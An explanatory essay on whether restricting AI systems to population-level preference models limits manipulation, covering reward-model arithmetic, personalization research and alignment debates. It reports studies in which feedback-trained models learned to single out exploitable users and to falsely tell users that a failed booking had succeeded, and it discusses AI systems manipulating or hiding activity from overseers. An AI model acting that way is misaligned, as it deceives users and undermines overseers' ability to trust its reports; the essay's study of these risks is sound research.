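# Modelling populations instead of individuals as a limit on AI manipulation

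## The proposal and where it came from

AI systems that advise people, sell to them or keep them company work from some model of what people want. One proposal for limiting manipulation by these systems is to keep that model coarse. A system that has learned what people in general want, and little about any one person, should be worse at manipulating that person. For example, a shopping assistant that has learned only that most people dislike missing a bargain can tell any customer that an offer ends on Sunday. An assistant that has learned that a particular customer buys things when lonely, usually late at night, can hold the same offer back until eleven o'clock on an evening when that customer has nobody to talk to.

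A *preference model* predicts which of several options people will choose or approve. Developers of large language models already build them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs for the same prompt, and the developer fits a preference model to their comparisons. This *reward model* then scores the language model's outputs during training. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that this method averages everyone's judgements into one signal and so serves a user who may not exist. If 60% of the people comparing answers like directness and 40% like careful caveats, the language model learns directness, and the 40% get a worse assistant. Gârbacea wants language models to learn individual preferences instead. The complaint also shows that pooled preference models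 are already standard in training, so developers could follow a rule in favour of them without inventing anything.

Among preference models, a *population-level model* makes the same predictions for everyone. A *group-level model* varies its predictions only by broad group, such as an age band. Cohen (2023) found group-level thinking in the European Union's draft AI Act, which treated some groups as susceptible to manipulation because of characteristics such as age, and the rest of the population as not susceptible. Cohen thought the draft missed the specific danger of AI's growing capacity to find individuals' vulnerabilities. An *individual-level model* bases its predictions on information about one particular person. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes such models, learned from what a single person does on a computer. The paper anticipates their use for targeted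 persuasion and strongly recommends keeping them on the user's own computer or personal infrastructure.

### Manipulation and persuasion

*Personalization* means changing a system's output according to who receives it, and much of it is harmless. For example, a tutor who uses football to explain fractions to a child who likes the sport is personalizing the lesson without manipulating the child. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons to assess. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, and manipulation, which subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes how manipulation often works through emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities that let it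 bypass deliberation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that it is hard to separate from legitimate influence. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent nudges somebody to stand up. The nudge may serve the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent sends it mainly to satisfy an insurer's requirements. The words, timing and data could be identical in both versions, with only the purpose differing. Limiting what a system has learned about people restricts its means of influencing them but not its purposes.

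Manipulation doesn't always need individual detail either. The assistant with the coarse model could invent the Sunday deadline, and this would work on many customers. It would exploit a *shared weakness*, a susceptibility to being misled or pressured that most people have and that a system can learn about without studying any one of them. Shared weaknesses are the main objection to the proposal.

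### *Thoughts on Human Models*

The blog post *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, is a well-known statement of the worry about what AI systems learn about people. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They asked safety researchers to put more effort into designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that work without models of humans.

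Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving of whatever looks good in the time available. A human model, in their sense, captures those procedures. Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers run it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics. If the system contains no model of people, a design's good appearance is decent evidence that it is good. If the system does contain one, the design may look good because it suits the people checking it. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human modelling raises the mutual information (how much can be learned about one quantity from another) between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to check them, which makes the check less independent. They compare this to a student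 who studies past papers instead of the subject, so that the higher the score, the weaker it is as evidence of what the student knows.

Kumar and Garrabrant extended the same point to manipulation. Hiding activity from overseers or manipulating them would be "much easier with access to a good psychological model of humans", because the system could infer what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They also wrote that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation" in the space of systems that engineers might build by accident, arranged by how far each departs from the intended design. A mistake in building a theorem prover would probably produce a bad theorem prover, but a mistake in building a system that predicts people accurately could produce one that uses its predictions against them.

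One commenter objected that this claim would also rule out harmless projects. In the commenter's example, a data scientist at a police department wants to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the crime database so that detectives can stop spending time on cases they will never solve. A system would need the same knowledge of which crimes go unsolved to plan the perfect crime, but the data scientist plainly should not drop the project because the two systems are so similar. The example is a fair objection to the claim as written, but it is persuasive partly because a logistic regression cannot act on anything. The answer is less obvious when the same predictor is inside a system that pursues goals and talks to people all day.

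Garrabrant restated the claim two years after the post, in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Closeness now meant that overseers could not tell the two activities apart. Garrabrant suggested that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for a legitimate purpose from one that models them to manipulate them.

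Shah agreed that tasks such as sales and marketing call for a lot of human modelling, and thought it worth steering AI towards physics and engineering instead. His main counterargument was that human oversight teaches a system about humans. When people check only a system's results, their feedback can reveal fairly little about them, but when they also check its reasoning, which both men thought important for safety, their feedback reveals a lot about what people notice and approve of. A developer who forbids human models therefore gives up much of the oversight that might have caught a manipulative system. Shah also doubted that the prohibition would hold in the long run, since a capable enough system with goals of its own would have reason to learn about people whatever its training had left out. He came away a little more interested in the idea but still unwilling to put resources into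 it. Garrabrant did not say the idea was likely to work either, only that it was neglected and that its risks were different enough to make it worth examining.

### A middle course, and who has proposed it

A coarse model of humans looks like the natural compromise between a full model and none at all. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that a system without any human model is hard to put to use, because human preferences are the most direct source of information about what behaviour is useful. A population-level model supplies much of that information. For the transit system, it would include passengers' dislike of long waits and of changing trains, but not which passenger panics in a crowd. Such a model also leaves room for the oversight that Shah wanted, so long as the developer pools the overseers' feedback. In the conversation, Shah insisted on treating human modelling as a scale from 0 to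 10, where Garrabrant had been speaking of systems that do it and systems that don't. A scale at least allows for the best setting to be somewhere in the middle.

The 2019 post did not propose this and came close to ruling it out. Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that researchers should model humans very well to the extent that doing so is a good idea, and not at all to the extent that it is a bad one. Their example of a human model is an accurate predictor of whether humans would say yes or no to described outcomes, which does not involve any particular individual. Their worry would also cover the reward models that developers build from many people's pooled judgements. Making a model coarser does not restore the independent audit either, since whatever makes a bad design look good to other people presumably affects the auditors too. The post therefore supports the premise that psychological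 knowledge helps a manipulator, but not the conclusion that coarse psychological knowledge is safe.

Garrabrant's restated claim raises a further problem, because a boundary between coarse and detailed modelling falls within human modelling, where Garrabrant expected inspection to fail. A developer could try to avoid this problem by controlling what information reaches the system instead of interpreting what the system does with it. Privacy tools are attractive for this reason. One example is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a computation's output barely depends on any one person's data.

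A closer ancestor is an entry on Arbital, a now-defunct reference site where Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote much of the material on alignment. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that its designers have prevented from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Arbital lists psychological manipulation of users among the problems this might ease, and one version would permit a somewhat richer model of the programmers' intentions, though never one good enough to manipulate them. Like the population proposal, it uses coarse models to guard against manipulation, but it restricts how deeply the AI understands minds rather than whom its information is about. A detailed general theory of human psychology would break Arbital's rule but comply with a rule that permitted only population-level models. In a comment on the entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment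 researcher, doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubted the benefit, arguing that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it.

Other writers have proposed parts of the idea. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that human cognitive models, "if sufficiently detailed", might let an AI system manipulate all of society. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, compares influence campaigns on social media to buckshot fired at broad groups and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles, and asks regulators to consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around individual users for persuasive purposes. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) would let a system remember low-stakes preferences such as tone and response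 length, but considers personalization a problem once the system infers vulnerabilities and emotional dependencies. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) suggests giving users the option of non-personalized alternatives. Gârbacea, by contrast, accepts that personalized models carry a risk of psychological manipulation but thinks developers can manage it by putting universal safety constraints around individual adaptation.

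None of these authors proposes limiting assistants to population-level models to reduce manipulation. That proposal seems to have no single author; it combines the premise of *Thoughts on Human Models* with Arbital's restricted model class and privacy researchers' concern about records on individuals. It also covers less than some developers have promised. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and population-level models mainly address the targeted kind.

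### Where individual detail enters a system

Limiting a system to modelling populations requires knowing how information about individuals gets into it. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) distinguishes between information embedded in the model by training, information the system stores in external files, and information in the current conversation.

Training data can contain details about individuals that nobody meant to include. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, warn that models trained on users' past behaviour may unintentionally exploit depression or gambling addiction. The assistant with the lonely customer could likewise exploit that loneliness through a pattern in the hours at which the customer buys, even if the data had no entry marked "lonely".

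The most visible route is a *user profile*, which is stored information about a user that a system reads before it answers. OpenAI gave ChatGPT an editable list of saved memories in February 2024 and extended the feature to all of a user's past conversations in April 2025, as Ireri recounts. Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have added similar features, and Google's can also draw on a user's Gmail, Photos and YouTube activity, according to the Hindustan Times article *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026). The article also describes a software engineer in Utah who told a chatbot about his separation so that it would stop including his wife in travel plans. The chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a bad day at work. This was clumsy more than sinister, but the late-night sales assistant could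 use a fact like a recent divorce.

Users do not choose most of what such profiles contain. Abhisek Dash and colleagues collected ChatGPT data that 80 users had requested under European data protection law, and found 2,050 stored memories belonging to 65 of them. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these without being asked, and 52% held detailed psychological information, according to UNIAN's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026). Some memories were guesses. When one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user loved Nirvana. The data predate a new version of the memory feature that OpenAI introduced in January 2026, so the percentages may have changed.

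The conversation itself is the hardest route to close. *In-context inference* means working out facts about a user from the current conversation, without having trained on that user's data. Rosenberg likens this to a thermostat. The system tries some influence, senses the person's reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats, and it doesn't need a file on the person beforehand. Training can reward this skill. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on simulated users' approval learned to use cues in the context to identify the 2% of users who were exploitable, and behaved normally with the rest. An assistant with a population-level model and no stored profile can still learn from a message sent at one in the morning that the user can't sleep and that nobody else is up.

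## What population-level and individual-level preference models contain

Whether a preference model can make use of that one-in-the-morning message depends on what the model takes as input and on the choices its developer fitted it to. Most reward models for language models start from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a score and makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

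chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of preferring A, a gap of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. A gap of −2 means 12%. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

### How a developer fits a pooled model

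A reward model is typically a language model altered to output a score instead of text. Its input is a prompt and a candidate answer. The developer adjusts the model until all the raters' choices, taken together, are as probable as possible under the formula. If the raters compared only two answers, A and B, and a share p of all their choices went to A, the best-fitting gap between A's score and B's is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, if 75% of the choices went to A, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

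This procedure does not record which choices came from the same person, so the fit has to treat disagreement between raters as noise in a single person's judgement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, and the rater's identity is their main example. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes two users, one who prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. The pooled scores of the two answers are about equal, as they would be if neither user had a preference.

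### The shared part and the personal part

One person's score for an answer can be written as a sum:

person's score = shared score + that person's deviation

A person's preference score is the sum of a shared score, which is the same for everybody, and an individual deviation, which averages to zero across the population. Suppose the shared score for opening with a safety warning is +1, and a user who finds warnings patronizing has a deviation of −3. That user's score is −2, but a population-level model outputs +1 for everyone, including this user. Pooling roughly preserves the shared score but discards how large the deviations are and who has them.

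Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a reward model that learns a small set of scoring directions shared by all users. Each user's weight on a direction is the sum of a population term, which is the same for everyone, and a deviation fitted to that user's choices alone. Setting every deviation to zero gives everyone the same model, so comparing accuracy with and without the deviations shows how much they add.

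On two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot answers, Eldagla and colleagues found no detectable benefit from modelling how each user deviates from the typical user. On one of them, Community Alignment, the model predicted about 67% of unseen choices, and deleting the deviations changed this by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Using five choices to estimate a new user's deviation made predictions about 1.2 points worse than treating the user as typical. The method does work when users differ greatly. In a test on artificial users with invented tastes, a user's own fitted deviation scored 40 points higher than another user's. The researchers acknowledge that the method could still miss real preferences that are weaker or take some other form.

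Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, used the same sum on pictures and got a different result. They scored images on 50 visual dimensions and fitted each of 631 users' weights as a population term plus a personal deviation. Personal weights predicted unseen choices with roughly 77% accuracy, 5.5 to 7.9 points higher than one set of weights for everyone. People may differ more in their taste for pictures than in their taste for chatbot answers, but the methods also differ, so the comparison is loose.

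A system can also model individual differences in order to discard them. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes how Community Notes does this with the user-written corrections it attaches to social media posts. It predicts each rating of a note from the rater's general generosity, the note's general quality, and how well the rater's politics match the note's. It then selects notes on the quality term alone. A note that only one side likes gets little credit, because the political match already accounts for its good ratings. The developers need individual-level estimates to isolate the quality term, but they act on a fact about the population.

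### Three meanings of "typical"

A population-level model is supposed to capture what people typically want, which could mean the average, the majority or the whole distribution of preferences. Averaging people's scores gives more weight to strong feelings, while taking the majority view counts everyone equally. A distribution records how many people hold each view and how strongly.

The answer most users prefer can differ from the one with the higher average score, and a pooled model doesn't reliably favour either. Suppose 60 of 100 users favour a brief answer over a long one by 2 points, while the other 40 favour the long answer by 4. The long answer has the higher average score, by 0.4 points. But with one comparison from each user, the brief answer wins about 54% of the time, so the pooled model scores it higher, in line with the majority. If the 60 favour the brief answer by only 1 point,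 it wins only about 45% of comparisons, and the pooled model scores the long answer higher even though most users still prefer the brief one.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens. A person whose scores for two answers differ by 4 already chooses the higher-scored one 98% of the time, and doubling the gap would barely change their recorded choices. Aiyer and Shao (2026) make the general point in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that single comparisons from many people reveal the average win rate, which can favour one answer while the average score favours the other.

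With three or more answers, the pooled model ranks them by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled choices produces this ranking. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries of three lengths. A third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium. Long and short tie for the highest average score, but medium wins about 50.3% of its comparisons against either of them, so pooling ranks it first even though nobody feels strongly about it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that more data would not help, because the fit converges to the Borda ranking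 even with infinitely many samples.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer showed. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. A population-level model therefore contains a compromise between people that depends partly on how its developer collected the data.

Getting the true average requires knowing more about individuals, at least during training. Shirali and colleagues show that, in general, no number of anonymous choices is enough to recover it, but that pairing each comparison with one other by the same rater allows a partial correction. Aiyer and Shao calculate how many times each person must repeat a comparison on the same task before a developer can rank answers by their average score. The number rises only slowly as the averages get closer together, but one comparison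 isn't enough. Real datasets often contain few comparisons per person. LM Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in January 2024, or fewer than three each on average. A developer may therefore have to keep records on individuals to train a good model, even if the model's predictions are only population-level.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested the models on a mix of data from raters told to judge which answer was more helpful and raters told to judge which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the visible text could account for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture. The drop showed that raters were applying different standards,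 even though the model had no record of who had applied which.

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), choices between two answers cannot identify the types of rater in a population, which requires rankings of three or more answers. A spread estimated from pairwise choices therefore depends partly on the method's assumptions.

A distributional model is still population-level as long as it gives the same spread whoever is asking. An average shows which message works best on people in general, but a distribution can also show that a small minority responds very differently. A manipulator might then think it worth finding out who they are.

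### PAL, a model with a few numbers per user

Individual-level models rarely learn each person's preferences from scratch, because most people supply too few choices. A common solution is to fit most of the model to everyone's choices and only a few numbers to each user's. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), short for pluralistic alignment, is a clear example.

PAL uses an existing AI model to turn each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. A further layer, which all users share, maps these lists into a space where answers that people regard as similar lie close together. PAL then places a handful of prototypes in this space. Each prototype is an ideal point, the spot where the perfect answer for a certain kind of person would lie. A real user's ideal point is a mixture of the prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so a user might be 70% the first prototype and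 30% the second. PAL predicts that users will like an answer more the closer it lies to their ideal point, and it predicts their choice between two answers from the difference in the answers' squared distances to that point.

During training, PAL fits the shared layer and the prototypes to all users' choices, and fits each user's weights to that user's choices alone. For a new user, it freezes everything else and fits that user's weights from a few comparisons. Until it has those comparisons, it can use the average of existing users' weights, which treats the new user as typical.

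Chen and colleagues tested this on choices between summaries of Reddit posts, using a version of PAL whose prototypes vary with the prompt. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, it correctly predicted about 92% of new users' choices, compared with 55% for a single model fitted to everyone. The two weights sum to one, so a single number described each user. However, the result overstates the method's ability because the preferences in this dataset were artificial. One group always preferred longer summaries and the other shorter ones, and a preference that simple is easy to infer from ten choices.

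On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real choices between images, PAL beat the best earlier model by only about 2.5 points, and Chen and colleagues report that even a version with a single prototype beat that model. They suspect that the dataset's raters are too uniform for personalization to help much. Bai and colleagues later found their gain of 5.5 points or more on users from an earlier version of the same dataset, so those users apparently had some individual tastes that a different design could capture. PAL also cannot describe a person whose tastes lie outside the range that its prototypes span, because it represents each person as a mixture of those prototypes.

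Group-level models fall between population-level and individual-level models. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that sorts users into clusters and fits one reward model to each. Larger clusters supply more data, which makes the fit less noisy, but they also mix more people who disagree. Because the clusters are based on people's choices, they need not match familiar categories such as age or sex.

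### When a pooled model can tell people apart

A developer can remove the personal part of PAL by replacing every user's weights with the average. But a model without user-specific weights is not necessarily population-level, as the arithmetic of pooling shows.

Suppose 100 users each compare a frank answer with a flattering one the same number of times. Ninety-eight of them prefer the frank answer 90% of the time, and the other two prefer it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 10%, or 88.4%, and the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.884 / 0.116), or about +2.0 in favour of the frank answer. The two unusual users hardly affect the gap, which would be about +2.2 without them. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to be frank with everyone, including the two who prefer flattery.

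Now suppose that the two unusual users often say in their prompts that they have no one else to talk to, and that the other 98 never do. The reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can score the frank answer differently when a prompt contains this cue, even though the developer has not recorded any names or fitted any personal weights. If the cue is in every prompt the two users write, the gap after the cue that makes the observed choices most probable is ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2.

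| Users | Prefer the frank answer | Best-fitting gap, no cue in the input | Best-fitting gap, cue in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 90% of the time | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| 2 | 10% of the time | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Ordinary fitting produces this reversal without anyone intending it, because the reversed scores predict the data better. An assistant trained on the new scores would learn to flatter people who say they are alone. Even an imperfect cue can change what the assistant learns. If two of the other 98 users also wrote the cue in all their prompts, choices after it would split evenly, the best-fitting score gap there would be 0, and the assistant would have no incentive to be frank with any of the four.

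A model trained on everyone is population-level only if its input carries no sign of who is asking. Deleting user names from the training data or deleting personal weights is not enough, because the prompt can still reveal who is asking. Even the population term in Eldagla and colleagues' method takes the prompt as part of its input. In the experiment where models learned to target the 2% of simulated users who were exploitable, the models identified those users from cues in the conversation.

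A developer can also build a model to use such information on purpose. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's scoring rule from a few of that person's choices, supplied in the input. The model's parameters are the same for everybody, but its predictions are individual-level. Unlike PAL's weights, a learned response to cues is not stored separately, where the developer could find and delete it.

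### Approval and interest

All these models, coarse or detailed, learn from what people choose or approve, which can differ from what is good for them. Stanford's *Aggregation* calls this the inversion problem and illustrates it with a smart pantry. The pantry's owner eats Doritos whenever it offers them, so it infers that the owner prefers Doritos, when the owner would rather eat something healthier and gives in because the crisps are there. The economics paper *How Are Preferences Revealed* distinguishes revealed preferences, which make sense of a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It lists five things that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. At least three of these apply to someone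 comparing two chatbot answers about a pension, because the subject is complicated, most people choose a pension only a few times, and the consequences arrive decades later.

Some evidence of this gap comes from real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare; the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, and one wrote, "it wasn't me".

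Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. The thumbs-up ratings come only from users who chose to leave them, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer to an assistant. Still, a reward model fitted to ratings like these would score the riskier conversations higher.

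Mistakes also have shared and personal parts. If one user falls for appeals to nostalgia and another for scientific jargon, their errors are mostly personal. Pooling largely removes such errors, while an individual-level model would keep them. But a mistake that most people make enters the shared score. If everyone picked the flattering answer 60% of the time, although the frank one would serve them better, the pooled model would score the flattering answer about 0.4 points higher.

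## The argument in four premises

If pooling removes personal mistakes and keeps shared ones, a population-level model should be less useful to a manipulator than an individual-level model. Whether the difference is large enough to justify a rule depends on four premises:

1. Manipulating someone reliably requires predicting how that person will respond.
2. Information about the individual makes those predictions, and so the manipulation, much more effective.
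3. Developers can keep that information out of a system.
4. The usefulness that people lose as a result is acceptable.

The proposal needs all four premises. If individual detail adds little, for example, an assistant with a population-level model can manipulate people almost as well as one with a file on each of them, so its developer gives up personalization with little reduction in the risk of manipulation.

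### Prediction, and trial and error

Premise 1 is stronger than the claim that inspired it. *Thoughts on Human Models* says manipulation is much easier with a good psychological model, which does not rule out manipulation without one.

A theorem about agents in general offers some support for the stronger claim. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that pursue multi-step goals in an environment with a finite number of states. They proved that if an agent does well enough at a varied set of such goals, an observer can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The observer offers the agent either-or goals. The agent's choice shows which alternative is more likely to succeed, and a series of choices narrows down the probability. Suppose an action has a certain effect half the time, and the agent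 achieves every goal of up to 51 steps at least half as often as the best possible agent would. The observer's estimate of that probability will be off by at most about 14 percentage points. The error shrinks as the agent improves or masters longer goals.

If a person is part of the environment, an assistant that can steer that person through a long series of steps must have learned something about how the person responds. This does not follow for goals that the assistant's next action settles. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at such goals even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities of how its environment responds. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible for a companion app that talks to someone for six months than for a single sales pitch.

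The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but nobody can see the whole state of another person's mind. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with a partial view and to less general agents. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that often fails needs a highly accurate model to achieve goals with very many steps. An imperfect agent with shorter goals doesn't need to learn about rare events, so a manipulator who wants something soon and can tolerate some failures might need only a coarse model.

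Training can also produce manipulation without any prediction by the system, because user feedback can select for manipulative answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, researchers started with a safety-trained language model, then repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and trained the model towards the answers that were rated well. The model found new tactics only through random variation in its answers, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to mark the model down for mentioning the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all. The experiment doesn't show what the model represented internally,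 but a lie about a booking can work on anyone who can't check it.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, and it has intent if it reasons or plans about how to influence them. The booking assistant had the incentive, but it could have learned to lie without anything like a plan. Carroll and colleagues add that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet. A shopping assistant could copy a false deadline from advertisements in its training data without having learned anything about how customers react.

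Even developers who avoid human models can end up selecting for manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that when auditors reject a design that looks flawed, the developers change the system and try again, which favours systems whose outputs fool the auditors. They consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its auditors, because it operates only once per audit.

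In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much a persuader has to find out about its target. The persuader tried to get the target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about them and withholding others. At first the target was a program that changed its choice only when the revealed facts gave it reason to, and the persuader had to ask about the program's knowledge and values. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 6% of these games, below the researchers' 10% benchmark for chance, while human persuaders won 29%. When o3 could see both the knowledge and the values from the start, it won 65%.

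People were easier to persuade than the program. Without seeing the targets' knowledge or values, o3 persuaded 51% of people playing an assigned role and 43% of people judging by their own values. It asked about their knowledge or values less than once per game on average, and mostly gave them a lot of facts. Information about the target may still have helped. When o3 could see people's own survey answers, its success rate rose from 43% to 94%. However, this was in only 18 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant under looser rules for excluding games.

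The persuasion in this experiment was not necessarily manipulation. The role-players never made a worse choice than the program would have made on the same facts, and sometimes made a better one. Newer models may also be better at asking questions than o3, which dates from April 2025. Still, the experiment shows that an AI system can persuade someone while learning very little about them.

Premise 1 therefore needs rewording. Reliable manipulation requires information about how people respond, but a system can get this from attempts as well as from a model. Trying appeals on many people reveals what works on most of them, and trying them on one person can reveal that person's weaknesses, though this takes time. If only one of twenty appeals would work on a particular customer, an assistant trying them in random order would need 10.5 attempts on average. A customer in a web shop would leave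 long before that, but someone who talks to an assistant every evening might not. To prevent individual manipulation, a developer has to limit both the information a system starts with and what it learns from each person's reactions.

### The gain from personalization

*Privacy as a component of AI alignment*, a short online post, describes the extreme case of premise 2, in which someone has a complete model of another person's mind and can phrase a request so that the person does exactly what the requester wants. Real persuaders know much less, so the practical question is how much their knowledge helps them persuade.

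The *gain from personalization* is how much better the best message for each person does than the single best message for everyone. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, derived a formula for it from a marketing problem. A shop can text its customers "sale ends today" or "there are only a few items left in stock". Suppose that the scarcity message works better on average, and that the shop measures each message by the chance that a customer buys, in percentage points. The formula uses three quantities:

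- δ (delta) is the difference between the two messages' average effects.
- σ (sigma) is the spread between people in their response to a given message, measured as a standard deviation.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between one person's responses to the two messages. At 1, the people who respond most to one message are exactly those who respond most to the other.

The spread and the correlation combine into θ (theta), which measures how much people vary in their preference for one message over the other:

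θ = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

gain = θφ(δ/θ) − δ[1 − Φ(δ/θ)]

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula comes from subtracting each customer's response to the scarcity message from their response to the deadline message. These differences form a bell curve with an average of −δ and a standard deviation of θ. Customers with a positive difference should get the deadline message, and each adds that difference to the total. Those with a negative difference should get the scarcity message, as they would have anyway, so they add nothing. The gain is the total divided by the number of all customers.

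Suppose σ is 10 points, so that about two-thirds of customers are within 10 points of the average, and δ is 2 points. If ρ is 0.9, θ is about 4.5 and the gain is 0.96 points. If ρ is 0.5, θ is 10 and the gain is 3.07 points. The average effects and the spread between people are the same in both cases, but the gain is more than three times as large in the second. The table adds two variations.

| Spread between people (σ) | Correlation (ρ) | Difference in averages (δ) | Customers who respond better to the weaker message | Gain from personalization |
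|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.9 | 2 points | 33% | 0.96 points |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 2 points | 42% | 3.07 points |
| 20 points | 0.9 | 2 points | 41% | 2.66 points |
| 10 points | 0.9 | 10 points | 1% | 0.02 points |

Choosing a message for each person may gain little even when people differ greatly. One reason is that their responses to the two messages can be highly correlated. Keen shoppers may buy after either message and reluctant ones after neither. Knowing who is keen lets a shop predict its sales well but doesn't help it choose between the messages. When the correlation ρ is 0.9, a third of customers respond better to the weaker message, but only by about 3 points on average.

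Choosing a message for each person also adds little when one message does much better on average. Shchetkina and Berman describe two imaginary experiments in which customers with higher incomes spend more after message A and less after message B. In the first, average spending is 24.5 after A and 26.5 after B, and choosing the message by income raises it to 26.9. In the second, income matters just as much, but the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, so B is better at practically every income and choosing by income adds nothing.

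The formula also assumes that the persuader knows how each person would respond to each message. The persuader cannot use differences between people that it cannot observe or predict. A shop that predicts badly may even do worse than one that sends everyone the same message. Shchetkina and Berman cite a study of personalized prices in which the results ranged from 31% worse to 15% better than the best uniform price, depending on the data available.

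A small gain from personalization means that the best single message for everyone works nearly as well as messages chosen for each person. Manipulation could still be strong, because the general message may itself be very effective. Restricting an assistant to a population-level model would then give people little protection.

### Two trials of flu-vaccination messages

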